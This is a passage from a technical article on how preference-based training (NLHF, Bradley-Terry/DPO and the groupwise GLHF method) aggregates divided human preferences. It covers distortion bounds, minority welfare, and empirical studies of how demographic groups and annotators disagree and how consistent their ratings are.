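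- If u is at least v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope 1/4. The left side is therefore at most β(u − v)/4. Since ℓ is never above 1/4, replacing v/4 with ℓv can only make this larger.
- If u is less than v, the left side equals −(σ(β(v − u)) − 1/2). Between 0 and β the curve lies above the straight line joining its endpoints, so the left side is at most βℓ(u − v). Replacing ℓu with u/4 can only make this larger.

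Now let π be the unbeaten policy and π* the policy with the highest average utility, and write W for average utility. Because the right side of the inequality is linear in u and v, averaging it over people and responses gives

0 ≤ P(π over π*) − 1/2 ≤ β(W(π)/4 − ℓW(π*)).

The first step holds because π is unbeaten, so it wins at least half the time even against π*. Rearranging gives

W(π*)/W(π) ≤ 1/(4ℓ) = (β/2) · (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

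| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Upper bound on NLHF's distortion | Share of the best average utility that this guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 48% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.0 | 20% |

The guarantee is better when people choose less consistently (lower β), but learning from them then takes more data. If errors in the preference model reduce the guaranteed win rate from 0.50 to 0.47, then by the same argument average utility can fall by a further 0.12/β, which is 0.03 at β = 4 and 0.24 at β = 0.5.

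Shirali and colleagues give an example of an ordinary loss within the bound. Three equally common types of people want a summary. With utilities rescaled from 0 to 1, the first type gets 1 from a long summary, 0.25 from a medium one and 0 from a short one. The second type has the reverse preferences. The third gets 0.25 from a medium summary and 0 from the others. Long and short summaries each give an average utility of 0.33, and medium ones give 0.25.

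Shirali and colleagues use this case to show that DPO, which behaves like Bradley-Terry reward learning here, promotes mediocrity. NLHF has the same effect. At β = 4, the medium summary beats each of the others with 50.3% of the vote, so the unbeaten policy always produces it. The distortion is 1.33, well below the limit of 2.07.

The proof also works if training keeps the policy close to a reference model, because the proof only requires that π* be among the permitted rivals. Gölz and colleagues show that NLHF with a KL penalty achieves the same fraction of the best average utility available to any policy that stays at least as close to the reference as the trained one. As with win rates, a group whose favourite response is rare in the reference model may gain little from this guarantee, even if the distortion is near 1.

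### Why no method can do better with one comparison per person

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than NLHF. In their construction, a minority gets a utility of 1 from one response, a, and nothing from the many others. The majority gets nothing from a and a small utility from every other response.

At β = 4, suppose the majority's small utility is 0.1. A majority member then rejects response a in 60% of comparisons, and a minority member picks it in 98%. If the minority makes up 17% of the population, the two effects cancel and every pair of responses splits the population 50/50. Average utility is 0.17 for a, about twice the 0.083 for any other response. But the comparisons look the same whichever response is the better one, so a method can only guess. With 100 responses, it picks a about 1% of the time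 and has a distortion of about 2.03. Shrinking the majority's utility and adding more responses brings the distortion as close as we like to the bound of 2.07.

In this example, a minority with an intense preference loses. The majority would lose very little by accommodating them, but no amount of this kind of data would show that.

If each person answers two questions, a method could find *a*. When people compare *a* with one response and then with another, about 30% pick *a* both times if their errors are independent, because the same minority keeps choosing it. The figure for any other response is 25%. NLHF can't use this difference because it pools the answers before computing anything. Gölz and colleagues show that, however many comparisons each person makes, the lower bound still applies to every method that gives little probability to a response that loses all its majority votes. These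 methods include NLHF and Bradley-Terry training.

### How reward learning compares

Without a KL constraint, Bradley-Terry training picks the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion is at most the square of NLHF's bound. The squared bound is 4.3 at β = 4 and 25 at β = 10. The square appears because the proof applies the straight-line inequality twice, first to compare the winner with the average sampled response and then to compare that average with the best response. The true worst case may be lower, but for large β it is at least about β, twice NLHF's figure.

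With a KL constraint, the distortion of Bradley-Terry training can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three responses, a, b and c. For example, let β = 10, and suppose nearly everyone gets utility 1 from c, 0.1 from a and 0 from b, while one person in 5,000 gets 1 from b and 0 from the others. The developer samples c about 25,000 times as often as a or b, so almost all comparisons involving a or b are against c. Both nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because its few supporters almost always choose it. Bradley-Terry training therefore gives b a higher score than a.

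This does no harm if the policy can answer c. But suppose the reference model almost never answers c, and the constraint keeps the policy from doing so much more often. The policy must then answer a or b, and it answers b. Average utility is about 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b, so the distortion is about 500. This time a tiny minority gets its favourite and everyone else is worse off. NLHF would choose a, which beats b with 73% of the vote.

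However, NLHF would first have to learn that people prefer a to b. With independent sampling, only about one comparison in 300 million would be between a and b. Unless the preference model can infer this preference from other comparisons, NLHF has an advantage in this example only with practically unlimited data.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of responses that people compare and the reference model's distribution. They study a version of reward learning that caps extreme scores before training the policy. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly as β times B, where B bounds the log of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions. If the compared responses come from the reference model itself, the distortion is of order β, the same as NLHF's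 up to a constant factor.

NLHF's advantage in average utility is therefore largest when a developer trains one model on comparisons of another model's responses. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of Bradley-Terry training can be unlimited, even at a fixed β, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, while NLHF's bound stays the same.

Shirali and colleagues looked for such effects in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They treated the four answers as competing responses and estimated the utilities of Republicans, Democrats and others from how often each group chose each answer. The answer with the highest Borda score was only the second or third choice of each group, while the answer with the highest average utility was the one Republicans liked best. A modest change in how often each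 answer served as an alternative also changed the Borda winner. The utilities are model estimates rather than respondents' own reports, so the result shows that the two rankings can differ on realistic data, but not which one would leave people better off.

### What a second comparison per person adds

A developer may care about how evenly a policy spreads its benefits, as well as about average utility. Single comparisons are even less informative about evenness than about the average.

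*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a short proof of the limit mentioned earlier, that single comparisons can't tell an indifferent population from a bitterly divided one. In the proof, each response has a list of features, and each person puts weights on those features. If half of the people have weights w and the other half have the opposite weights, −w, then whenever one half picks a response with probability p, the other half picks it with probability 1 − p, so every comparison splits 50/50. This is true for any w, including zero, when everyone is indifferent.

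Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that a second comparison from each person removes this limit, because it identifies the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then optimise any objective that depends on that distribution, including ones that penalise inequality. A single comparison is also enough if people report whether their preference is strong, for almost any cut-off between strong and weak. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier econometrics result to show that one choice among three responses can also be enough, under mild conditions and if the options vary enough.

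These results depend on assumptions about utility. In the model of Ge and colleagues, a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's known features, the vector of weights has the same magnitude for everyone, and the developer can find pairs of responses that differ in any chosen direction. They show that one comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility. This is consistent with the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues, which uses a population where the minority has far more at stake than the majority. Giving everyone weights of the same magnitude rules out such populations, so the developer doesn't have to infer the intensity of the minority's preferences from the data.

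The assumptions also settle who is badly off, which comparisons alone never show. Suppose group 1 gets 0.9 from y and 0.5 from z, while group 2 gets 0.2 from y and 0.4 from z. The worst-off group does better under z, where it gets 0.4 instead of 0.2. Now lower both of group 1's utilities by 0.5 and raise both of group 2's by 0.4:

| | Group 1: y | Group 1: z | Group 2: y | Group 2: z | Better for the worst-off group |
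|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | z |
| Shifted utilities | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | y |

Each group's preference between y and z is as strong as before, so its members would answer every comparison the same way. But the response that is better for the worst-off group has changed. If the groups are equally large, y's average utility is 0.1 higher than z's in both cases.

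Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities pass this test. Maximising the lowest utility fails, and so does maximising Nash welfare, the product of utilities. Ge and colleagues can handle such objectives because their model fixes what counts as zero utility. A developer who doesn't trust that model needs some other information about how well off people are, such as ratings on a common scale.

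Knowing which comparisons came from the same person still helps to raise average utility. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons by the same person to correct part of DPO's error. But they also find that a method that trains the policy directly from comparisons can reliably reach the best average utility only if it discards the pairs of responses on which the types disagree. This is true even if one person of every type judges every pair. To use the discarded pairs, a developer would have to train a separate reward model for each type.

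### When the average is ideal and a group gets nothing

Low distortion for the population does not guarantee low distortion for each group. In a 60/40 split where everyone gets 1 from their favourite response and nothing from the other, the unbeaten policy's average utility is 0.6. No single policy can do better, so its distortion is exactly 1, but the minority's distortion is infinite because it gets nothing.

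The proof of the bound fails for this group at its first step, because a win rate of one half across the whole population doesn't guarantee the same rate within the minority. The straight-line inequality still holds, since it applies to any set of people. To get a welfare guarantee for a group, a developer therefore needs a policy that no rival beats within that group.

Brodkey and colleagues designed Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) to meet this condition for many groups at once. They call a fixed set of probabilities over the responses a *lottery*, and their policy can give people different lotteries depending on their groups. Each group's outcome is compared with the single lottery that has the highest average utility for its members. In the 60/40 example, GLHF would learn to answer y to the majority and z to the minority, and both groups would have a distortion of 1. The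 distortion for the population would be below 1, because the policy would do better than any single lottery.

If the groups didn't overlap, a developer could run NLHF separately in each. But someone who is young, a parent and a coffee expert belongs to three groups and can receive only one lottery. Splitting ten overlapping groups by every combination of memberships would create up to 1,024 groups, most with too few comparisons.

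One policy can still do at least as well as every rival lottery in every group. An opponent could choose a rival lottery for each group and then pick a group at random, with any probabilities. The developer can respond by giving each person a mix of the rival lotteries for their own groups, in the proportions in which that person would face them. On average, each person then compares their lottery with an identical one, so the two tie. Since the developer can answer every opponent this way, von Neumann's theorem implies that such a policy exists.

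### How GLHF learns

GLHF looks for this policy by keeping a lottery and a weight for each group. Each round has four steps:

1. A user arrives, and the algorithm mixes the lotteries of the user's groups. Groups with larger weights have more influence on the mix.
2. The user compares two responses. In the more efficient version, one comes from this mix and the other is drawn at random from the remaining responses.
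3. In each of the user's groups, the algorithm shifts the group's lottery towards the winner and away from the loser.
4. It raises a group's weight if the group's own lottery would have done better than the mix in that comparison, and lowers it if the lottery would have done worse.

The final policy averages the policies from all the rounds. The weights keep any one group from losing out for long. If a group's own lottery kept beating the mix, its weight would keep growing. No weight can grow without limit, because the mix always ties with itself, so the comparison raises some weights only by lowering others. Step 3 keeps each group's lottery close to the best one for that group.

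Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no fixed lottery beats the policy in group k by an average margin of more than

8√(RH/(T·p)) + 8RH/(T·p).

T is the number of comparisons, p is the group's share of the population, and R is one less than the number of responses. H grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. If this margin is ε, the straight-line inequality implies that the group's average utility is at least

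4ℓ · (the best it could get from one lottery) − 2ε/β.

As ε shrinks, each group's distortion falls to at most NLHF's bound for the whole population, which is 2.07 at β = 4. No method can guarantee lower distortion in general, because group membership may be unrelated to preferences.

The bound on a group's distortion is much lower when its members mostly agree. Suppose a group's best lottery gives its members an average utility of 0.8, and their individual favourites would give them 0.85. With β = 4 and plenty of data, the group's distortion is then at most 1.07.

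A small group needs as many comparisons from its members as a large one. With four responses, six groups and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a margin below 0.1 takes about 190,000 comparisons from each group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, collecting that many from it takes about 19 million comparisons overall, unless the developer deliberately recruits the group's members.

### Two tests of GLHF

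The first test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. Brodkey and colleagues rescaled the ratings to use them as utilities. They generated one comparison for each person in the training data, assuming that people always pick the coffee they rated higher. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The researchers measured welfare using the ratings of people left out of training.

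In the second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas who differed in age, education, technical background and taste in writing. The researchers combined these ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents. The table shows the distortion of the group that fared worst, averaged over repeated runs.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
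|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with one group for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every response equally often, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nearly all of GLHF's advantage over NLHF comes from treating groups differently, since it barely outperforms NLHF when all users are in one group. The advantage is clear in the coffee test, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.25 for the difference.

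The untrained lottery also beats NLHF by a wide margin on the coffee test. NLHF lowered welfare for several subgroups there, so someone concerned only with the worst-served group would have done better not to train. This wasn't true of the second test, where two of the six answers were factually wrong and the untrained lottery gave a wrong answer a third of the time.

The coffee figures are all fairly low because the design required every lottery to stay close to uniform. No lottery could serve one coffee more than about 73% of the time, and the same limit applied to the benchmark. A looser limit would let a policy favour a group's preferred coffee more strongly, and could widen the differences between methods.

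GLHF did far better in both tests than its theory guarantees, so the theory does not explain these results. If people always choose the response they rate higher, β is infinite and so is the bound on distortion. The formula also guarantees little with only about 3,000 comparisons. It ensures that no lottery beats the policy by a margin above 0.85 across the whole population, and the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups.

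Brodkey and colleagues also repeated the tests with inconsistent answers. At β = 4, GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.09 on coffee and 1.06 on the answers about the sky, compared with 1.27 and 1.32 for NLHF. When answers were much noisier, at β = 0.5 and β = 1, the version of GLHF that compares random pairs did slightly worse on coffee than the untrained lottery but still better than NLHF.

The choice of groups limits what the coffee test can show. The researchers had worked with the dataset before, and they chose the groups by judgment after looking at a reserved part of the data. They deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average, which are the groups that gain most from separate treatment. In the second test, they chose the groups by a fixed rule, but the respondents were all one language model prompted to play different people, so their disagreements came from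 the prompts. Real readers with the same ages and education might disagree less, or about other things. Both tests used a handful of fixed responses, so they don't show whether the method works when a language model writes its own answers to many prompts.

To use GLHF, a developer has to name the groups before training and know which ones each user belongs to, during and after training. Brodkey and colleagues point to custom instructions, settings and stored memories as sources of this information, but a user without an account might reveal none of it. Without the information, GLHF can do no better than a single lottery for everyone. Whether a model should treat people differently based on this information is a separate question.

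The guarantee also covers only the average within each group. If parents are a named group and 60% of them want y, the other 40% could again get nothing, unless they also belong to another named group that shares their preference. Naming more groups adds little error in theory, because the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But the developer has to identify the right groups, and a minority with no visible trait in common can't be named.

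## How far do real groups of users disagree?

How much an unbeaten policy harms minorities depends on what real users prefer, which we can learn only from data. If every group's majority prefers the same response on nearly every prompt, no group loses much as a group. But if groups often have opposite majorities and the same people keep losing, the earlier example of a permanent minority describes real users fairly well. Researchers have measured several kinds of disagreement over model answers, but few set out to count who gets outvoted.

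### Young and old people prefer different models

The largest of these studies, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), compares whole models rather than single answers. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK through their employer, Prolific, which finds paid participants for research. Each participant picked a topic and talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns. They judged which model was better overall and on four narrower criteria, with ties allowed. The framework, called HUMAINE, uses a statistical model that extends the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each of 28 language models one overall score, plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics.

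Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second among younger people and tenth among older people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and among older people in both countries.

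In the fitted model, most young Americans prefer Magistral to Gemini, while most of the population as a whole prefers Gemini. A rule that picked one language model for everyone by majority vote would go against the young Americans' preference.

But ranks can make differences look larger than they are. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a slight change in opinion can move a model several places, and we can't tell from a shift of 2.8 places what share of young people disagree with their elders. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and the most common subjects were health, sport and technology, so political groups might differ more in conversations about politics.

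### People in the same country want different values in an answer

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied which individual answers people prefer. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each sample to the country's adults on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses to each. One response was a model's default answer. For most prompts, the other three ranged from traditional to secular values, or from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression, with a balanced response in the middle.

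The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. In all five countries the averages clustered around the middle, but many people fell clearly to one side on both scales. The results were surprisingly similar across countries, given that the two scales come from the World Values Survey, where they separate countries well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people's nationality matters less when they want a wedding toast than when they answer survey questions about God or abortion.

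Some of the spread within countries is probably chance. Each person saw about 14 prompts that used these scales, perhaps seven per scale. If someone picked at random among the three curated responses on seven prompts, their average would vary around the middle with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A fair number of such people would seem to have firm values when they had none. The comparison between countries is safer, since this noise largely averages out over 3,000 people.

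Recorded disagreement also depends on which answers people see. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers that reflect diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. If all the answers express similar values, a divided population will look united because nobody can choose an answer that expresses different ones.

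To test how this affects training, the researchers had a language model label comparisons by picking the more traditional answer, then trained a small Llama model on the labels with DPO. The trained model's answers were more traditional than the original model's in 49% of tests when the comparisons used ordinary sampled answers, which is no better than chance, and in 81% when they used the deliberately varied answers. Most existing preference datasets use ordinary sampling, so they probably understate how far people's values differ.

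### Groups rate the same answers differently

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, using a five-point scale for each. The answers came from an older model without safety training, so that raters would see some objectionable ones.

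| Group | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% less toxic, 21% less stereotyped |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 28% more sensitive, 27% more emotionally aware |
| Black participants | White participants | 58% more sensitive, 44% more emotionally aware |
| People aged 51 to 60 | People aged 18 to 30 | 41% less helpful |

These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they most likely describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not the rating itself. If half of the White participants called an answer emotionally aware, 44% higher odds would mean that 59% of Black participants did. If half of the women called an answer toxic, about 45% of the men would.

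If one group's odds of supporting something are 44% higher than another's, their majorities differ only when the second group's support is between 41% and 50%. On more lopsided questions, the majorities agree, though support is still higher in the first group.

Ali and colleagues also report that raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. That figure is weak evidence of disagreement between groups, because each answer had about three raters and a one-point difference between any two of them counted as disagreement. Three people choosing at random on a five-point scale would disagree 96% of the time.

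The group differences carried over into training. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on each group's ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on ratings by liberals, White participants and women scored 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness or toxicity than models trained on ratings by conservatives, Black participants and men, respectively. Training on every rating also reduced toxicity by 53% more than training on majority votes. But lower toxicity according to GPT-4o-mini doesn't mean that the outvoted raters would have liked the model better.

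### How often does a group's majority differ?

None of these three studies appears to report how often a group's majority prefers a different response from the overall majority, and most preference datasets can't be used to calculate this. Two of the best known, Anthropic's HH and PRISM, have only one person's judgment for each prompt. HH contains comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, while PRISM covers 1,500 people's conversations with models, often about values and controversial subjects. DICES has several raters for each conversation, but they judged whether it was safe rather than which response they preferred.

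OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues built in 2023 from Pew Research Center surveys, has enough respondents per question to compare groups. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) sorts the respondents into 13 groups by party, gender, education, income and marital status, and finds each group's most common answer. But the respondents answered survey questions and never saw a model's reply. The similarity between countries in the YouGov study suggests that survey differences may not carry over to everyday requests.

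*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) used OpinionQA and PRISM to compare reward models' opinions with those of different groups. How closely they matched depended mainly on the reward model, not the group. On PRISM, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 for the worst reward model to 0.93 for the best.

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released, comes closest to having the data needed to count reversed majorities. It holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. With so few people per prompt, though, a simple count would find divided groups where there are none. Suppose five of the ten belong to a group that prefers y to z by 60% to 40%, just like everyone else. There is still a 32% chance that most of those five will choose z. A statistical model that pools many prompts,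 as HUMAINE's does, would give a better estimate.

### Most of the variation lies within groups

The variance in people's answers to a question is the variance between group averages plus the variance within groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports this split for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Political views account for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% in confidence in banks. The rest is variation among people with the same political views.

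It would be easy to conclude that politics hardly matters, but a small share of the variance can go with opposite majorities. Take a choice between two responses and two groups of equal size, and let p be the overall support for y. If support is p + d in one group and p − d in the other, the share of variance between the groups is

d² / (p(1 − p)).

| Support for y in group 1 | Support for y in group 2 | Share of variance between groups | Opposite majorities? |
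|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 34% | 10% | Yes |
| 56% | 44% | 1.4% | Yes |
| 95% | 65% | 14% | No |

The groups in the last row differ more by this measure than those in the first, but both groups in the last row prefer y. Whether the groups' majorities conflict depends on both how far apart the groups are and how close the overall vote is.

The first row also shows how much a developer could gain by treating the groups separately. A policy that always answers y satisfies half of all users, while answering y to group 1 and z to group 2 satisfies 66%. Even then, a third of each group gets the answer they like less.

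Ali and colleagues measured agreement within groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For toxicity, alpha was 0.35 among White raters, 0.44 among Black raters, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives and 0.38 among both men and women. Members of the same group evidently had quite different ideas of what is toxic.

People's ratings of text show a similar pattern. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) analysed 1,000 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. Ratings differed significantly by gender, age and education, but the differences were small. Converting the test statistics to Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), gives about 0.12 for gender, 0.15 for age and 0.11 for education. A comment calling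 women's studies "dumb" got the top rating from people under 30 and the bottom rating from most people over 50, though one person in their early fifties also gave it the top rating.

Men in that sample found the comments slightly more offensive than women did, with average ratings of 1.77 and 1.58 out of 5. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men found the answers less toxic than women did. The two studies used different texts and questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a developer can't measure how men and women differ in one setting and assume the same difference elsewhere.

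### Do values and taste predict better than demographics?

If people in the same group disagree this much, demographic labels can't predict individuals well. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found better predictors of a person's judgments than demographic labels. Orlikowski and colleagues used the person's own past ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues used the person's values.

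Combining demographic labels sometimes reveals differences that the separate labels miss. Petrova and colleagues tested this with tie rates, the share of comparisons in which people couldn't choose between two models. In the US, age and politics had almost independent effects, and their interaction accounted for only 7% of the variation between groups defined by both labels. In the UK, the interaction between politics and ethnicity accounted for half of the variation. But some of the UK groups were tiny, with only 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK, so part of that half may be noise. Another limitation is that tie rates measure how decisive people are rather than what they prefer.

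Language models can't reliably stand in for minority raters. Occhipinti and colleagues asked 23 open models to rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, first without instructions about perspective and then as a member of a particular demographic group. They compared the results with 43,402 ratings by 971 people. Without an assigned perspective, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters. Telling a model to answer as a member of a minority group tended to move its ratings further from that group's real ratings, especially for offensiveness.

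Simulated groups also exaggerate the effect of group membership. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation in models' simulated attitudes to gender roles, compared with 10% among real people. For confidence in banks, the models' figure was as high as 67%, compared with 1.5%. A developer who tested a training method on such groups would find sharp conflicts along group lines that real users don't have.

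Demographic groups are still useful for noticing that a policy serves some people worse, as HUMAINE's results for age show, but much less useful for deciding which answer a particular person wants. That person's past ratings are a better guide, but a new user has none.

### Are the same people outvoted each time?

No dataset described here answers this question. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports how often annotators disagreed with the most common label in four datasets of online comments and posts. The averages ranged from 26% for violence to 47% for offensiveness. Like pooled comparisons, these averages don't show whether the same people were in the minority each time or whether the minority changed from item to item.

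The spread of individual dissent rates would show whether dissent is random or concentrated in the same people. Suppose each person judges 25 shared prompts, and people disagree with the majority on 35% of them on average. If dissent is random, individual rates will cluster around 35%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the same people dissent repeatedly, the spread will be much wider, and some people will dissent on nearly every prompt. A researcher would have to leave each person's vote out of the majority they are compared with, to avoid counting people as their own supporters.

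Community Alignment has most of the data such a test needs. It records who made each comparison, the median annotator completed 26 conversations, and many annotators judged the same prompts. The test would be a start, although its result would describe paid annotators answering mostly everyday prompts.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Some of it suggests that different groups are in the minority on different questions, at least when we define groups by demographic traits. In the study by Ali and colleagues, gender predicted ratings of toxicity, age predicted ratings of helpfulness, and politics and ethnicity predicted ratings of sensitivity. Political views also matter more for questions about gender roles than for questions about banks.

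On the other hand, past ratings could hardly predict later ones if people had no lasting differences. Some of those differences are only in how people use a scale. A strict rater who marks everything down won't necessarily lose any votes between two answers. Other differences are in what people want. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss", where some users want an answer that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. A religious user in a mostly secular population would probably lose the vote on that prompt and on the next one about grief.

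The users in the minority may differ from topic to topic but stay the same within each topic. If so, how often a user is outvoted depends on which topics they ask about. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets would rarely notice being in a religious minority, but a person who uses it mainly for personal advice could be outvoted most of the time.

### Who the annotators are

Everything so far concerns the people researchers managed to recruit. Preference training can reflect only the preferences of its annotators, who may differ from the users.

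Suppose a group makes up 30% of users but only 5% of annotators. Everyone in it prefers z to y, while 65% of everyone else prefers y. Then 54.5% of users prefer z, but about 62% of annotators prefer y. Without a KL penalty, NLHF and Bradley-Terry training would both produce a policy that always answers y, even though the group is part of a majority of users who prefer z. A worst-group objective doesn't weight groups by size, but its estimate of this group's preferences would still come from only 5% of the comparisons.

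Real annotator pools can be very small. Zhang and colleagues note that 115 people labelled Anthropic's HH dataset, and that 28 of them produced most of the labels. Even if a developer drew 28 people at random from the public, there would be about a 24% chance that none of them held a view held by 5% of the public.

Recruiting a representative pool is hard even for researchers who try. Zhang and colleagues wanted the annotators for Community Alignment to match each country's generative AI users on age, gender, ethnicity and education. In India, 69% of participants were men and only 4% were 55 or older. Older annotators struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, so all annotators had to know some English, which probably kept out less educated people in the other four countries. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers could select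 subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they gave up on balancing education.

A developer who knows the shares can correct for them by weighting the comparisons. In the example above, each comparison by a member of the group would get a weight of 30/5 = 6, and every other comparison a weight of 70/95, or about 0.74. The weighted vote then matches the users' vote on average, and z wins. Weighting reduces precision, so 10,000 comparisons weighted in this way are only about as informative as 4,300 from a representative sample.

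*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) either weights annotators or chooses panels by lot within demographic quotas. It acknowledges that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Weighting assumes that the annotators from a group resemble the users from that group. For example, older people who coped with unfamiliar software may not want the same answers as those who gave up, and giving them more weight would not restore the missing views of those who left.

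Spending more of the budget on poorly understood groups from the start can be cheaper. Mehrotra and colleagues use language models to estimate each age group's ratings and collect human ratings to correct the estimates. Their method learns where the models' errors are largest, gathers more human ratings there, and reweights the results to correct for the imbalance. For politeness, it collected an average of 12.2 ratings from people over 50 instead of 9.2, and the average error for that group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points.

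Developers also decide what to do with the disagreement they find. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers and explain what makes an answer good, and released the resulting dataset, CoVal, as a tool for understanding disagreement. But OpenAI says that when it used public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, it focused on preferences shared across the crowd. That is a sensible way to find uncontroversial changes, but it doesn't resolve the questions that divide people.

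### How much of the disagreement is real?

All of these measurements assume that annotators prefer the answers they pick. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often false. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Other people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A vote between two such answers would partly reflect chance.

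People who would agree about the answers may also choose differently because they interpret the question differently. When asked which response is more helpful, one annotator may look for information and another for emotional support. Each can be consistent, so asking them again won't reveal the misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedy is a clearer question rather than a policy that serves two groups.

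People sometimes give different scores when they rate the same or similar things more than once. In PRISM, there were 683 pairs of very similar items where the same person rated both items, and in 20% of these pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36%, although some of those pairs differed in meaning. For pairs that meant the same thing, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

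Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 large discrepancies between ratings of identical items in PRISM. They attributed 57% to people with no real opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. Because these percentages cover only the large discrepancies, they don't show that most annotators have no opinions. A person's scores can also change while their preferences stay the same, because PRISM participants saw several responses side by side. A plain greeting may score higher next to a poor answer than next to a lively one.

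Repeated comparisons are better evidence for preference training, but there are few of them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose each person has a fixed preference but picks the other response by mistake with probability e, independently each time. The two choices then match with probability

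(1 − e)² + e².

A match rate of 68% corresponds to e = 0.2, so people would choose the response they really prefer 80% of the time. The real figure may be higher than 80%, since people could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a mismatch. The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people and 75 comparisons.

Random errors like these make groups look more alike than they are, and make each group look more divided. Suppose one group prefers y by 70% to 30% and an equally large group prefers z by the same margin. Differences between the groups then account for 16% of the variance. If everyone errs 20% of the time, the recorded splits shrink to 62/38 and 38/62, and the between-group share falls to about 6%. Noise is therefore a poor reason to dismiss group differences.

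With enough data, random errors don't reverse a majority either, as long as both groups err equally often. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that real errors don't fit these assumptions. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful.

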